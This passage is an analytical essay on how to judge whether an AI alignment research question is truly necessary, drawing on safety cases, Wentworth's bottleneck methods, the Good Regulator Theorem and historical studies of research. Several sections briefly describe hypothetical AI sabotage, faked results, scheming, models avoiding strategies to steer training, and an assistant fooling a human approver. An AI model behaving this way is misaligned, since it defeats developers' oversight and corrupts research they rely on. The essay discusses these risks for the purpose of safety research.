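A safety argument can also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), split the probability of disaster into two parts:

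P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments is flawed, and in those cases the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument. American weapons designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

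### Safety cases

In some industries, operators have a formal duty to argue that a system is safe before using it. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases. In such a document, the author argues step by step, and with evidence, that the risk of using a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting is acceptably low. The operator has to make this argument, and the regulator does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous.

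Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but the developer's controls would prevent it.
- It could cause one despite the controls, but it can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers with a good record judge that it is safe.

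A developer needs a sufficient argument, or combination of arguments, but doesn't have to show that it is the only one available. So putting the burden of proof on developers does not make Berg's questions necessary in general. A developer who argues that her system is too weak to do serious harm may not need to know much about how it learns, but one who argues that her system is trustworthy may need to know a great deal.

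The argument also depends on when she has to make it. In September 2026, OpenAI made a statement about safety cases for training frontier models, the most capable new ones. Before training begins, there is no finished system to test, so a developer has to rely more on predictions of what the system will be able to do and how it might behave during training. That makes questions like Berg's more pressing, though the developer could still avoid some of them by limiting what the system can access while it trains.

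Researchers disagree about how far this burden extends. In another online discussion, one commenter wanted to place it on anyone who claims they can make potentially very dangerous systems safe. Another agreed that a company would bear this burden if it claimed that specific techniques made a specific dangerous model safe. But they thought the history of technology gives good reason to expect sincere safety research to help, because people generally solve hard problems by working on easier, related ones first. The first commenter asked whether controlling a system that learns by itself is like the problems engineers have solved before, such as steering rockets. Their disagreement had moved from the burden of proof to the prior, as we would expect from the earlier table.

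### Objections to reversing the burden

A strong form of the precautionary principle requires people to prove an activity safe before they begin it. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, a well-known version of the principle, puts the burden of proof on the proponents of an activity that threatens health or the environment.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objected that there are risks on every side. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. If regulators may not take any step that might do serious harm, they can neither approve a drug nor withhold it. The same difficulty arises for AI if a delayed system would have helped find treatments, or if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on.

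Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) criticizes versions of the principle that treat the mere possibility of a catastrophe as enough to justify a precaution. People can imagine almost anything leading to a catastrophe, including the precaution itself. The physicists in Berkeley had a better reason for concern than mere possibility, because they could name the reaction and calculate how much energy it would release.

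A formal duty to prove safety may also produce documents without making a system much safer. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, partly because the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A developer who wants to proceed has a similar incentive to look for evidence that her system is safe, so someone independent has to look for evidence of danger.

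These objections count against a rule that bans everything nobody has proved safe, but they don't rule out a narrower one. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), argued that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the principle used to justify it must not also rule it out. A regulator who delays a system for six months because the system might help someone build a weapon should therefore ask whether the delay carries a comparable risk. The developer can reasonably be left with the burden of proof if the delay only postpones some useful software, but the regulator shares that burden if the delay is likely to give a more reckless rival the lead.

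## How to show that a question is necessary

Someone who says that a field must answer a question can't examine every path to the goal, because nobody has thought of most of them yet. She needs a way to learn something about the paths she hasn't seen.

### Looking for a way around the question

Wentworth described one such method when he criticized Berg's list:

1. Collect a wide variety of approaches to the goal.
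2. Look for subquestions that are clearly crucial to all of them.
3. Try to invent further approaches that avoid those subquestions.
4. Work out why the attempts fail, which will probably show why the subquestions are necessary.

Suppose a family wants to get a piano into a third-floor flat. They could carry it up the stairs, use the lift, or have a crane swing it in through a window. All three plans seem to depend on the size of the piano. The family then looks for a plan that doesn't, and realizes that a workshop could take the piano apart. The size of the whole piano no longer matters, but the largest part still has to fit. Hiring someone to build a piano inside the flat has the same problem, because the materials have to come in through some opening too. So the family can avoid the question of whether the whole piano will fit, but not whether the largest piece will, because any plan,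 including one nobody has suggested, has to bring the pieces in through an opening. They don't have to measure anything to find out, since they could carry the parts up and see whether they fit.

Berg denied Wentworth's charge that he had reasoned from a single approach. He gave the example of a chart in his sequence that covers both AGI modelled on the brain and AGI built with existing machine learning methods.

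If Berg's account is accurate, he carried out the first two steps, but nothing in his reply shows that he tried the third. He asked Wentworth for a counterexample, which left that step to the critic. Berg also counted any approach that dealt with architectures, bad outcomes and control "of some sort". A subquestion worded that loosely will pass the second step almost automatically.

Finding a way around a question refutes the claim that it is strictly necessary, but failing to find one only supports the claim. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident that a question is necessary, and that if a way around it exists, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. Ten attempts would then miss it about 11% of the time, so after ten failures she should be about 90% confident. But suppose also that if a way around exists, there is a 50% chance that it is of a kind nobody in her field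 would think of. The same ten failures should then raise her confidence only to 64%, and more failures by her colleagues could never raise it above 67%. One attempt by an outsider could be more informative than a hundred by her colleagues, because the outsider might think of ways around the question that they would not.

### Robust bottlenecks

Later in 2022, Wentworth described in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* how he chooses research problems. A high-school student who wants to become a doctor can follow a standard plan because the steps are known, but someone in 1940 who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier, what we now call a transistor, had no standard plan to follow. Nobody had built one, and the first concrete attempts failed because of mistaken assumptions that were hard to identify.

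Wentworth's advice for 1940 is to look for robust bottlenecks, subproblems that stand in the way of many different plans. He would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields, charges and conductivity inside them. Whenever a result looked weird, he would have worked out which variables he had to control to reproduce it. He thinks this work would have been useful in many possible worlds. In the actual world, it might have drawn attention to very pure silicon, the impurities deliberately added to it, and the surfaces where different materials meet.

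He chose these strategies in hindsight, so the example is weaker than it looks. It also shows how easy it is to define a bottleneck too narrowly. The first working transistor, built at Bell Labs in December 1947, used germanium. Someone who insisted in 1940 that the field had to learn to purify silicon would have been wrong, though learning to purify semiconductors would have been a good use of her time.

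A question can be a robust bottleneck without being necessary. Suppose a researcher has ten plans, and eight of them depend on solving the same subproblem. If some surprise rules out all but one plan, and each is equally likely to survive, there is an 80% chance that she will still need to solve the subproblem. That is a good reason to begin there, but it doesn't make the subproblem necessary, because two of her plans avoid it. Wentworth claims only that a bottleneck shared by plans with different assumptions is more likely to remain one when the assumptions turn out wrong.

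A change in his own plans was a small test of the idea. He had planned to align AI with human values, then decided that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better target. He found that he still needed most of his work on abstraction. One commenter liked the post but found it vague and wanted more examples. That criticism is fair, because the post gives no rule for deciding when two plans differ enough to count separately.

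### When researchers converge on the same problem

Wentworth offered more evidence that abstraction was a robust bottleneck. If a problem holds up many approaches, people who start with different agendas should run into it as they make progress. He reported that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two other alignment researchers, had arrived at roughly the same cluster of problems over the previous year.

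Agreement among researchers that a problem is a bottleneck is stronger evidence if they reached that view independently. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of settling on a problem if it is a real bottleneck and a 20% chance if it isn't. If three researchers settle on it independently, their agreement is 27 times as likely if the problem is a real bottleneck as if it isn't. If two of them followed the third, the ratio is only 3 to 1. If all three share an assumption that would have led them to the problem anyway, their agreement is almost no evidence.

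These three were not isolated from one another. Wentworth said he had occasionally talked to Garrabrant about the topic in person. When a reader asked which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, he said he didn't think Garrabrant had published much on it yet. Wentworth has also said that he can influence the field by making it widely known that useful lines of research are converging. That may be good for the field, but it makes later convergence less informative, because people may join a line of research after hearing that others have.

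They may also share assumptions, such as the belief that alignment first needs a scientific revolution. A commenter under *Paradigm building the hierarchical question framework* thought this belief was common at MIRI, where Garrabrant worked. People who hold it would probably turn to foundational problems like abstraction whether or not every path to safe AGI requires solving them.

Stronger evidence would come from someone who rejected the belief and had hoped to manage without a theory of abstraction, but found that she needed one. We would also have to count the researchers who worked just as long and never ran into the problem.

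Berg could have used the same argument, since he had found his questions in every approach he knew. If that shows only that people share a way of talking about the subject, then the agreement of three people on abstraction may also show only that.

### Proving that there is no way around

A proof can cover paths that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone has eight stones and a balance that compares two at a time, and wants to find the heaviest. She has to rule out the other seven, and she can rule out a stone only if it loses at least one comparison. Each comparison has at most one loser, so she needs at least seven comparisons. This holds for every procedure that uses only the balance, but it doesn't apply if she can read the weights off labels.

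Berg's architecture question seems suited to a proof of this kind. He argued that controlling a thing generally requires understanding how it works, and a well-known theorem appears to show this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulating a complex system requires modeling it. They hoped to relieve designers of the "nagging fear" that others would judge their models a waste of time. They concluded that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory".

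The proof is short. The system can be in various states, and the regulator responds to each state with an action, perhaps choosing at random. State and action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

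Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could reduce the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So if the regulator is optimal, all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. We can then keep just one of those actions for each state without changing any outcome. The result is a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state, and a regulator that follows such a rule counts as a "model" of the system.

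This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A rule for choosing actions counts as a model even if it assigns the same action to every state. The agent who dunks both packages, wherever the bomb is, therefore counts as having a model of its location, though she never learns it. So the theorem doesn't rule out a remedy that works for every architecture, and researchers who used one would count as having modelled the architecture without knowing which one they had. The measure of success is also odd, since a heating system that reliably kept a house at minus 40 degrees would be optimal.

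Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of the limits. They wrote that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". They also remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make any assertion true, including the one in their title.

Later critics were harsher. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He objected that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out, and that a regulator counts as a model even if it only copies that state as its output. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that many artificial agents perform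 tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different theorem, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They account for the agents without apparent models by allowing these beliefs to be trivial.

People have nevertheless cited the 1970 paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A blog note, *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says people usually take the theorem as a strong argument that AI needs model-based methods, though its author admits to having read a tutorial instead of the original paper. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem tells us anything about consciousness but accepts that every good regulator must contain a model. When a claim of necessity rests on a theorem, readers should therefore check how the theorem defines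 its main terms.

Wentworth also repaired the result. A mountain guide, for example, sees the weather data at dawn but can take only a short note with her. Later she learns whether she is leading a picnic, a climb or a boat trip. If she had known it would be a picnic, "bring umbrellas" might have been enough. But if any two different forecasts would call for different decisions on at least one of the possible trips, her note has to preserve the whole forecast. The forecast is the probability of each kind of weather given the data, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

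The repaired theorem needs four conditions. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, its information has to arrive in stages, it has to store as little as possible, and the later information must be able to give it enough different problems. If any of these fails, the regulator no longer needs a model. For example, if the guide has plenty of paper, she can copy out the raw data instead of making a forecast. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the older result to outcomes that are partly random.

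A recent theorem states its limits more clearly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps. It succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They show that an observer who sees how it chooses between competing goals can work out how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most:

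√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a 50% probability and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and at most 14 if it succeeds half as often as a perfect one.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes it completely and can get from any state to any other. They also prove that nobody can recover a useful model from an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, so the conclusion doesn't apply to every competent system. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers environments that the agent observes only partially.

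This result holds for any agent architecture, so it is the kind of constraint Wentworth hoped a general theory would supply. It doesn't settle his dispute with Berg, because it is about what a capable agent must have learned, not whether the people who build the agent must know the same things or anything about its architecture.

### Working backwards from an argument for success

Nobody has a comparable theorem about safe AGI. Researchers can instead write out an argument that a particular system would be safe and see which steps they can't yet support. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) did this for UK AISI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

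They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. To make it honest, developers train it through debates in which a second AI looks for flaws in its answers and people judge the points that remain in dispute. One copy of the first AI answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre, which the developers reset after each session of perhaps 12 hours.

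A developer who wanted to use this argument would have to defend four claims, and each leads to research questions.

| Claim | A question that follows from it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | How can developers tell that a model isn't avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them? |
| Debaters who play that well rarely give wrong answers | Can a debater win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find? |
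| The error rate stays low during use | Does continued training keep up with new kinds of task? |
| A low error rate can't lead to unacceptable harm | How much damage can a few bad decisions do before the next round of training? |

Buhl and colleagues write that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument based on the sketch. For example, they don't know how to get the guarantee described in the first question, though they list several early ideas.

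The argument fails if the developer can't defend one of the claims, so she has to answer these questions to complete it. But the system might still be safe, and a different argument might show that it is. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments, which might make a decent case even if each has flaws. They also expect that better debate methods could replace the one they had in mind.

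A question that looks unavoidable in other work can also turn out to be unnecessary. Many researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Buhl and colleagues think they wouldn't have to look for scheming directly if they could trust the training signal and show that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. Berg's question about timelines isn't among the four claims either, and the developer answers Berg's question about architecture by choosing what to build.

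One assumption in the sketch is that small changes in the probabilities fed into the new debate method don't greatly alter its result. If that is false for some question, the method gives no answer rather than a false one. If it is false for most questions, the system is of little use. The assumption is therefore necessary for the system to be useful, but it isn't directly required for safety.

The choice of argument affects which questions people notice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after developers have built it. In established industries, engineers use safety cases to think about hazards throughout a system's life. Someone who works backwards only from release may overlook a question she needed to answer before training.

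RAND, an American research organization, developed a more general version of this method for the US Army. James Dewar and colleagues described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail within the period that the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, the planners look for three things:

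- a signpost, an event that would warn them that the assumption is failing
- a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold
- a hedging action, which prepares them in case it fails

In the debate sketch, a signpost might be an experiment showing that a model avoided a strategy it could have used. Developing better ways to detect this would be a shaping action, and preparing tighter limits on what the system can do would be a hedge. The method is useful because it goes beyond calling an assumption important. But a load-bearing assumption is necessary only for the plan that depends on it, and planners may not notice their deepest assumptions.

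Trimming a plan doesn't remove this limit. In an online discussion about how to divide up hard problems, one participant recommended removing every subproblem the solution can do without, so that all the remaining ones are necessary. Another replied that a different set of subproblems might also work. For example, someone locked out of her house can get in with a ladder and an open window. She can't trim that plan, because neither is enough alone, but she needs neither if a neighbour has a spare key.

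### Fields that may have no central problem

All these methods are most useful when a few hard problems hold up everything else. In 2025, Wentworth used a parable to recommend work that helps however the main problem gets solved. Some friends are planning a drive to Los Angeles, and Alice is working out the main route while the others look for ways to help. If they work out the details of one road, they may waste their time because Alice may choose another, so they should do things that will be useful on any route.

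One commenter objected that a helper can reasonably prepare for a particular highway if they think there is a 65% chance that Alice will take it. If the preparation would be worth 10 units on that highway and nothing on any other, its expected value is 6.5, which is better than a job worth 5 on every route. Wentworth agreed, but he was more concerned with cases in which nobody knows the possible routes.

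Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether most fields have a central problem. He said that in many fields, people mainly improve small components that work together without complicated interactions. His examples included medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess and work to make current AI systems more capable.

When progress comes from many small improvements, researchers may have to answer most of the questions without having to answer any particular one. Suppose ten independent improvements would each multiply a machine's performance by 1.1. Together they would make it about 2.6 times as good. To double the performance, engineers need any eight of the ten, so they could leave out any one or two.

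Wentworth replied that fields basically always have central problems, but that some fields, including deep learning, have already solved theirs and have only small improvements left to make. This is possible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whenever a field seems to have no central problem, he can say that it used to have one. We would have to look at the field's history to find out whether an earlier problem blocked progress on everything else.

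A mechanical engineer in the same discussion gave some support to both men. He said that a team designing a new surgical robot usually has one main difficulty, working out what the robot has to do. Greenblatt's description fits standardized work better, because people already know the requirements. When another participant pointed out that a single product isn't a whole field, the engineer agreed that progress in robotics as a whole looks more like many small advances. But he thought that one or a few large bottlenecks often hold the field back in any five-year period. He named vision and batteries as the current ones, and suggested processing speed or motor power for 10 to 15 years earlier. A problem can therefore be central to a field for a few years but not throughout its history, so an agenda that says a question must be answered should state the period for which that holds.

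Wentworth and Greenblatt still disagreed about AI safety. Wentworth thought it extremely obvious that a new paradigm would make much current safety work obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt doubted that people would necessarily need one before they could hand safety research over to AI.

### The first method applied to a small question

Suppose a developer wants an AI research assistant to do useful work for a year without causing a catastrophe. A colleague says she must find out before release whether the assistant will keep learning while people use it. To check this claim with Wentworth's method, she first collects approaches that differ from one another.

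| Approach | Why the answer seems crucial |
|---|---|
| Test the assistant thoroughly before release | The results may no longer apply if it changes afterwards |
| Train it by debate before and during use | The argument depends on its continuing to learn |
| Restrict what it can reach | Restrictions that hold it today may not hold it once it has learned more |

The question appears in all three, so her colleague's claim passes the second step. She then tries to invent an approach that doesn't depend on the question, and thinks of restoring the assistant from a saved copy after every job. Restoring it erases anything it has learned and does no harm if it has learned nothing. She therefore doesn't need to know whether the assistant learns between jobs, just as someone can sterilize an instrument without checking whether it was already sterile.

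But a long job might give the assistant time to change before she restores it. She could make the jobs shorter, but then she has to know how short they need to be. She could have a person approve every action, but then she has to know that the assistant won't learn to fool that person in the meantime. Leaving it switched off would avoid the problem, but then it would do no work.

These attempts all fail because each safeguard was checked against the assistant as it was at the time, and so depends on how much the assistant can change before the next check. She has found a way to proceed without answering her colleague's question, which was whether the assistant learns at all. She still needs to know how much it could change between checks, though a rough upper limit may be enough.

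She still hasn't proved that this question is necessary, but her reason covers every safeguard that works only up to some level of ability, including those she hasn't thought of. To get around it, somebody would have to find a safeguard that works however capable the assistant becomes.

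## What past discoveries show about necessity

When researchers make a discovery by first answering a particular question, they show that this approach works. If they never looked for another way to make the discovery, they haven't shown that the question had to be answered.

When researchers succeed after answering a question, their success shows only that they had the answer and perhaps used it. Hindsight is much better at refuting claims of necessity than at confirming them, although Berg expected it to show whether a question had been necessary.

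### Counting the research behind successful weapons

In the mid-1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 had paid off. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology in each one that its predecessor had lacked, then interviewed people until they found whoever had the original idea. They counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, as one "event".

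The teams documented 710 events, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969). They classed 91% as research in technology, such as developing a material or showing that a device could do a particular job, and 9% as research in science. In an earlier summary, Sherwin classed 0.3% of events as undirected science, which researchers do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

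The project also gives some idea of how often engineers had their answers in advance. Officials approved at least three of the systems after being wrongly assured that the necessary science and technology were already available. One of the three was Lance, a battlefield missile, and about 41% of its events took place after development had started. For Minuteman II, an intercontinental missile, the figure was about 60%. These late events made it hard to agree on a fixed price beforehand, but both missiles eventually entered service, so even if the engineers needed all these answers, they didn't need them all before they began.

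Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, acknowledged that his teams had studied only successes. He still assumed that a way of managing research was less effective if it had produced fewer results that were used. His data can't support that, because measuring how often research gets used also requires counting the results that nobody used. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws together a later series of studies with a similar limitation. They covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which went into production.

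### Why a second study found the opposite

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. It traced the research events behind five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (then used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a way of studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists did without a practical aim.

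| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Successes traced | 20 pieces of military equipment | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | About 1945 for most technology, 1935 for science | 1850s |
| How it sorted events | Mainly by the kind of work | By the purpose of the work |
| Main result | 91% technology, 9% science | About 70% non-mission research |

Much of the difference comes from how far back each study went. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. If a weapon designed in 1960 depended on science from 25 years earlier, that science dated from 1935, at the edge of the period Hindsight covered.

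The longer period doesn't necessarily give the right answer. Isenson remarked that counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the weapons would give a total far larger than the number of recent events. The further back a study goes, the more dependence on basic science it will find, and there is no obvious year at which to stop.

The definition of an event also affected the results. Hindsight counted only what was new in a weapon compared with its predecessor, so it excluded any science that both relied on. Sherwin and Isenson, in *Project Hindsight*, reported that only 10% of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier system. The comparison was bound to favour recent work, so this figure is weaker evidence for the importance of recent research than it sounds. The comparison also suited weapons that improved on older ones, whereas TRACES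 chose innovations that were new in kind and probably owed more to recent science.

Both sponsors got results that supported the research they paid for. This doesn't show that either result was wrong. The two are compatible, since a better torpedo may depend mostly on engineering and the first electron microscope mostly on physics.

Neither study measured necessity, though Isenson's argument for giving every event equal weight comes close to a claim about it. He asked what use the transistor would have been in a missile's guidance computer if capacitors had still been large and leaky. He was right that the computer as built needed both parts. But engineers who lacked one kind of capacitor might have found another, and a substitute for the transistor would have been much harder to find. To compare how necessary the two parts were, one has to ask what else the engineers could have used.

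Isenson did make one judgement about necessity, that it was "hardly likely" that people unversed in wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could have invented the transistor. He may be right, but the 710 events don't establish it. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a solid-state amplifier in 1925, before Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation. As far as anyone knows, Lilienfeld never got a useful one to work. Perhaps he needed the theory to build a working device, though not to conceive of it, or perhaps he mainly lacked pure enough materials.

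### The research behind medical advances

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, worried that politicians would apply the lessons of Hindsight to medicine. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs. With the help of consultants, they then identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" behind these advances. For open-heart surgery, the list included blood typing, anticoagulants and a pump that adds oxygen to the blood.

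They selected 529 key articles from this research and found that 41% had no clinical aim at the time and 62% described basic research. Unlike Hindsight's researchers, they explicitly claimed necessity, defining a body of knowledge as essential if people had to develop it before an advance could reach its present state. But they also counted an article as key if it had an important effect on the direction of later research, which it could have even if somebody else would have published the same result a month later.

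Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, criticized the study as unscientific and called for bigger and better studies. For one thing, nobody could tell how Comroe and Dripps had chosen the physicians who proposed the advances. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They sent their final questionnaire to 1,758 health workers, 45% of whom replied, and mechanical ventilation came top.

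They got stuck at the next step because they couldn't find a workable definition of "essential". Under a strict definition, every advance had much the same history, from basic discovery through animal studies to human trials. Under a looser one, the list grew to include engineering and statistics. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to a woman about to give birth prematurely could help her baby's lungs, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining them was arguably essential to the treatment's adoption, though not to its discovery.

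Grant and colleagues concluded that nobody could repeat the original study as reported. They instead took papers on five of the advances from 1995 to 1999, collected the papers these cited most, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. They reported that between 2% and 21% of the research in the fourth generation was basic, though the highest figure in their table is 23%.

These figures differ from 62% partly because the studies defined basic research differently. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even when the aim was clinical. Grant and colleagues mainly classified papers by journal. So a paper on how a drug lowers blood pressure could be basic in one study and clinical in the other. In addition, between 34% and 55% of the fourth-generation papers, depending on the advance, were in journals that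 had no classification.

Citations are a poor guide to what later work depends on. Doctors who use a ventilator rely on the gas laws without citing Robert Boyle, and researchers often cite papers they didn't need. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their own results.

The steroid treatment for premature babies came from research on a different question. In the 1960s, Graham Liggins was studying what starts labour in sheep. He gave some of the animals steroids, and lambs born so early that they should have struggled to breathe had well-aerated lungs. A trial in women followed in 1972. A 1965 list of questions that researchers must answer to save premature babies would probably have left out the onset of labour in sheep. Studying that question still helped, though people could have found the treatment another way.

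### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. So engineers built and sold steam engines for more than a century without the theory that Wentworth took as his model.

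Engineers also greatly improved steam engines. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, let the cylinder stay hot and cut fuel use by more than half. In Cornwall, engineers published monthly reports of how much water each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how they learned from one another's designs. The average performance of the reported engines more than tripled between the 1810s and the 1840s.

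This refutes any claim that people had to understand thermodynamics to build a useful heat engine, or even a much better one. The theory mattered more later. Rudolf Diesel learned as a student in Munich that steam engines turned only about 6% to 10% of the fuel's heat into work, and that Carnot's limit allowed far more. He set out to build an engine that came closer to the limit, and by 1897 he had one that reached about 26%. He had to abandon much of his original design along the way, so he had learned from the theory that a large improvement was possible, but not exactly how to achieve it.

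Asking about air pressure would give a different result. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had shown decades earlier that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Denis Papin had described a small steam cylinder that worked this way in 1690. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. If he relied on it, then scientists had answered one important question before he built his engine. The same engine can therefore serve as an example of technology that came before science or after it.

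### Scurvy and a cure that people partly lost

In 1747, James Lind, a surgeon in the Royal Navy, took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who got oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty within a week. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in the 1790s, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. It did this without knowing about vitamin C, which researchers identified in 1932.

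In the 1860s, the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and storage and contact with copper destroyed much of that. The switch seemed harmless because people thought acid prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as sour as lemons. For a while few people noticed the difference, partly because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors got back to fresh food sooner. Then scurvy struck George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, although the crews had drunk lime juice through the winter. Kenneth Carpenter tells the story in *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986).

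Some doctors now doubted that juice had ever worked and blamed scurvy on tainted meat. When scurvy broke out on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, the men switched from tinned meat to fresh seal and recovered, because fresh seal meat contains vitamin C. The theory was wrong about what causes scurvy, but it led them to a remedy that worked.

People could cure scurvy without knowing why the cure worked, but they couldn't tell which changes would ruin it. They didn't need the explanation to keep the cure, since a navy could have kept it by continuing to buy lemons. They needed to know more when they wanted to replace the lemons with something cheaper or easier to obtain.

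Nobody needed to know the chemistry of scurvy to warn the navy that lime juice was a weaker remedy than lemon. In 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs on a poor diet get something like scurvy. Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used the animals to compare juices, and reported in 1918 that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon. Another 14 years passed before anyone identified the vitamin.

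### McCarthy and Hayes on what AI would require

With steam and scurvy, we choose the supposedly necessary question afterwards. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named theirs in advance in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They argued that a program needs a general representation of the world to act intelligently in it, and that designing such a program requires "commitments about what knowledge is and how it is obtained". They also thought that designers would have to work out what it means for one thing to cause another, and for someone to be able to do something.

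John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed writing facts about the world as statements in logic, from which a program could deduce what to do. They soon ran into a difficulty they called the frame problem. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that somebody who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might have to state separately that each action leaves each unrelated fact unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that could take up to 100,000 statements.

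Engineers built today's leading AI systems differently. They train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then train it further on people's judgements and on tasks with checkable results. Nobody writes down that telephones stay where they are, but if a story says that a woman has a phone and then that she looks up a number, such a system will normally continue as though she still has the phone. McCarthy and Hayes might reply that these systems are not fully intelligent, but that gets harder to defend as the systems get better at acting in the world.

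A better reply is that the systems settle these questions implicitly. A model that reliably keeps track of the phone in effect relies on an assumption about what persists. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support, because it shows that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The engineers also worked from assumptions of their own, such as that a system could learn about the world by predicting text.

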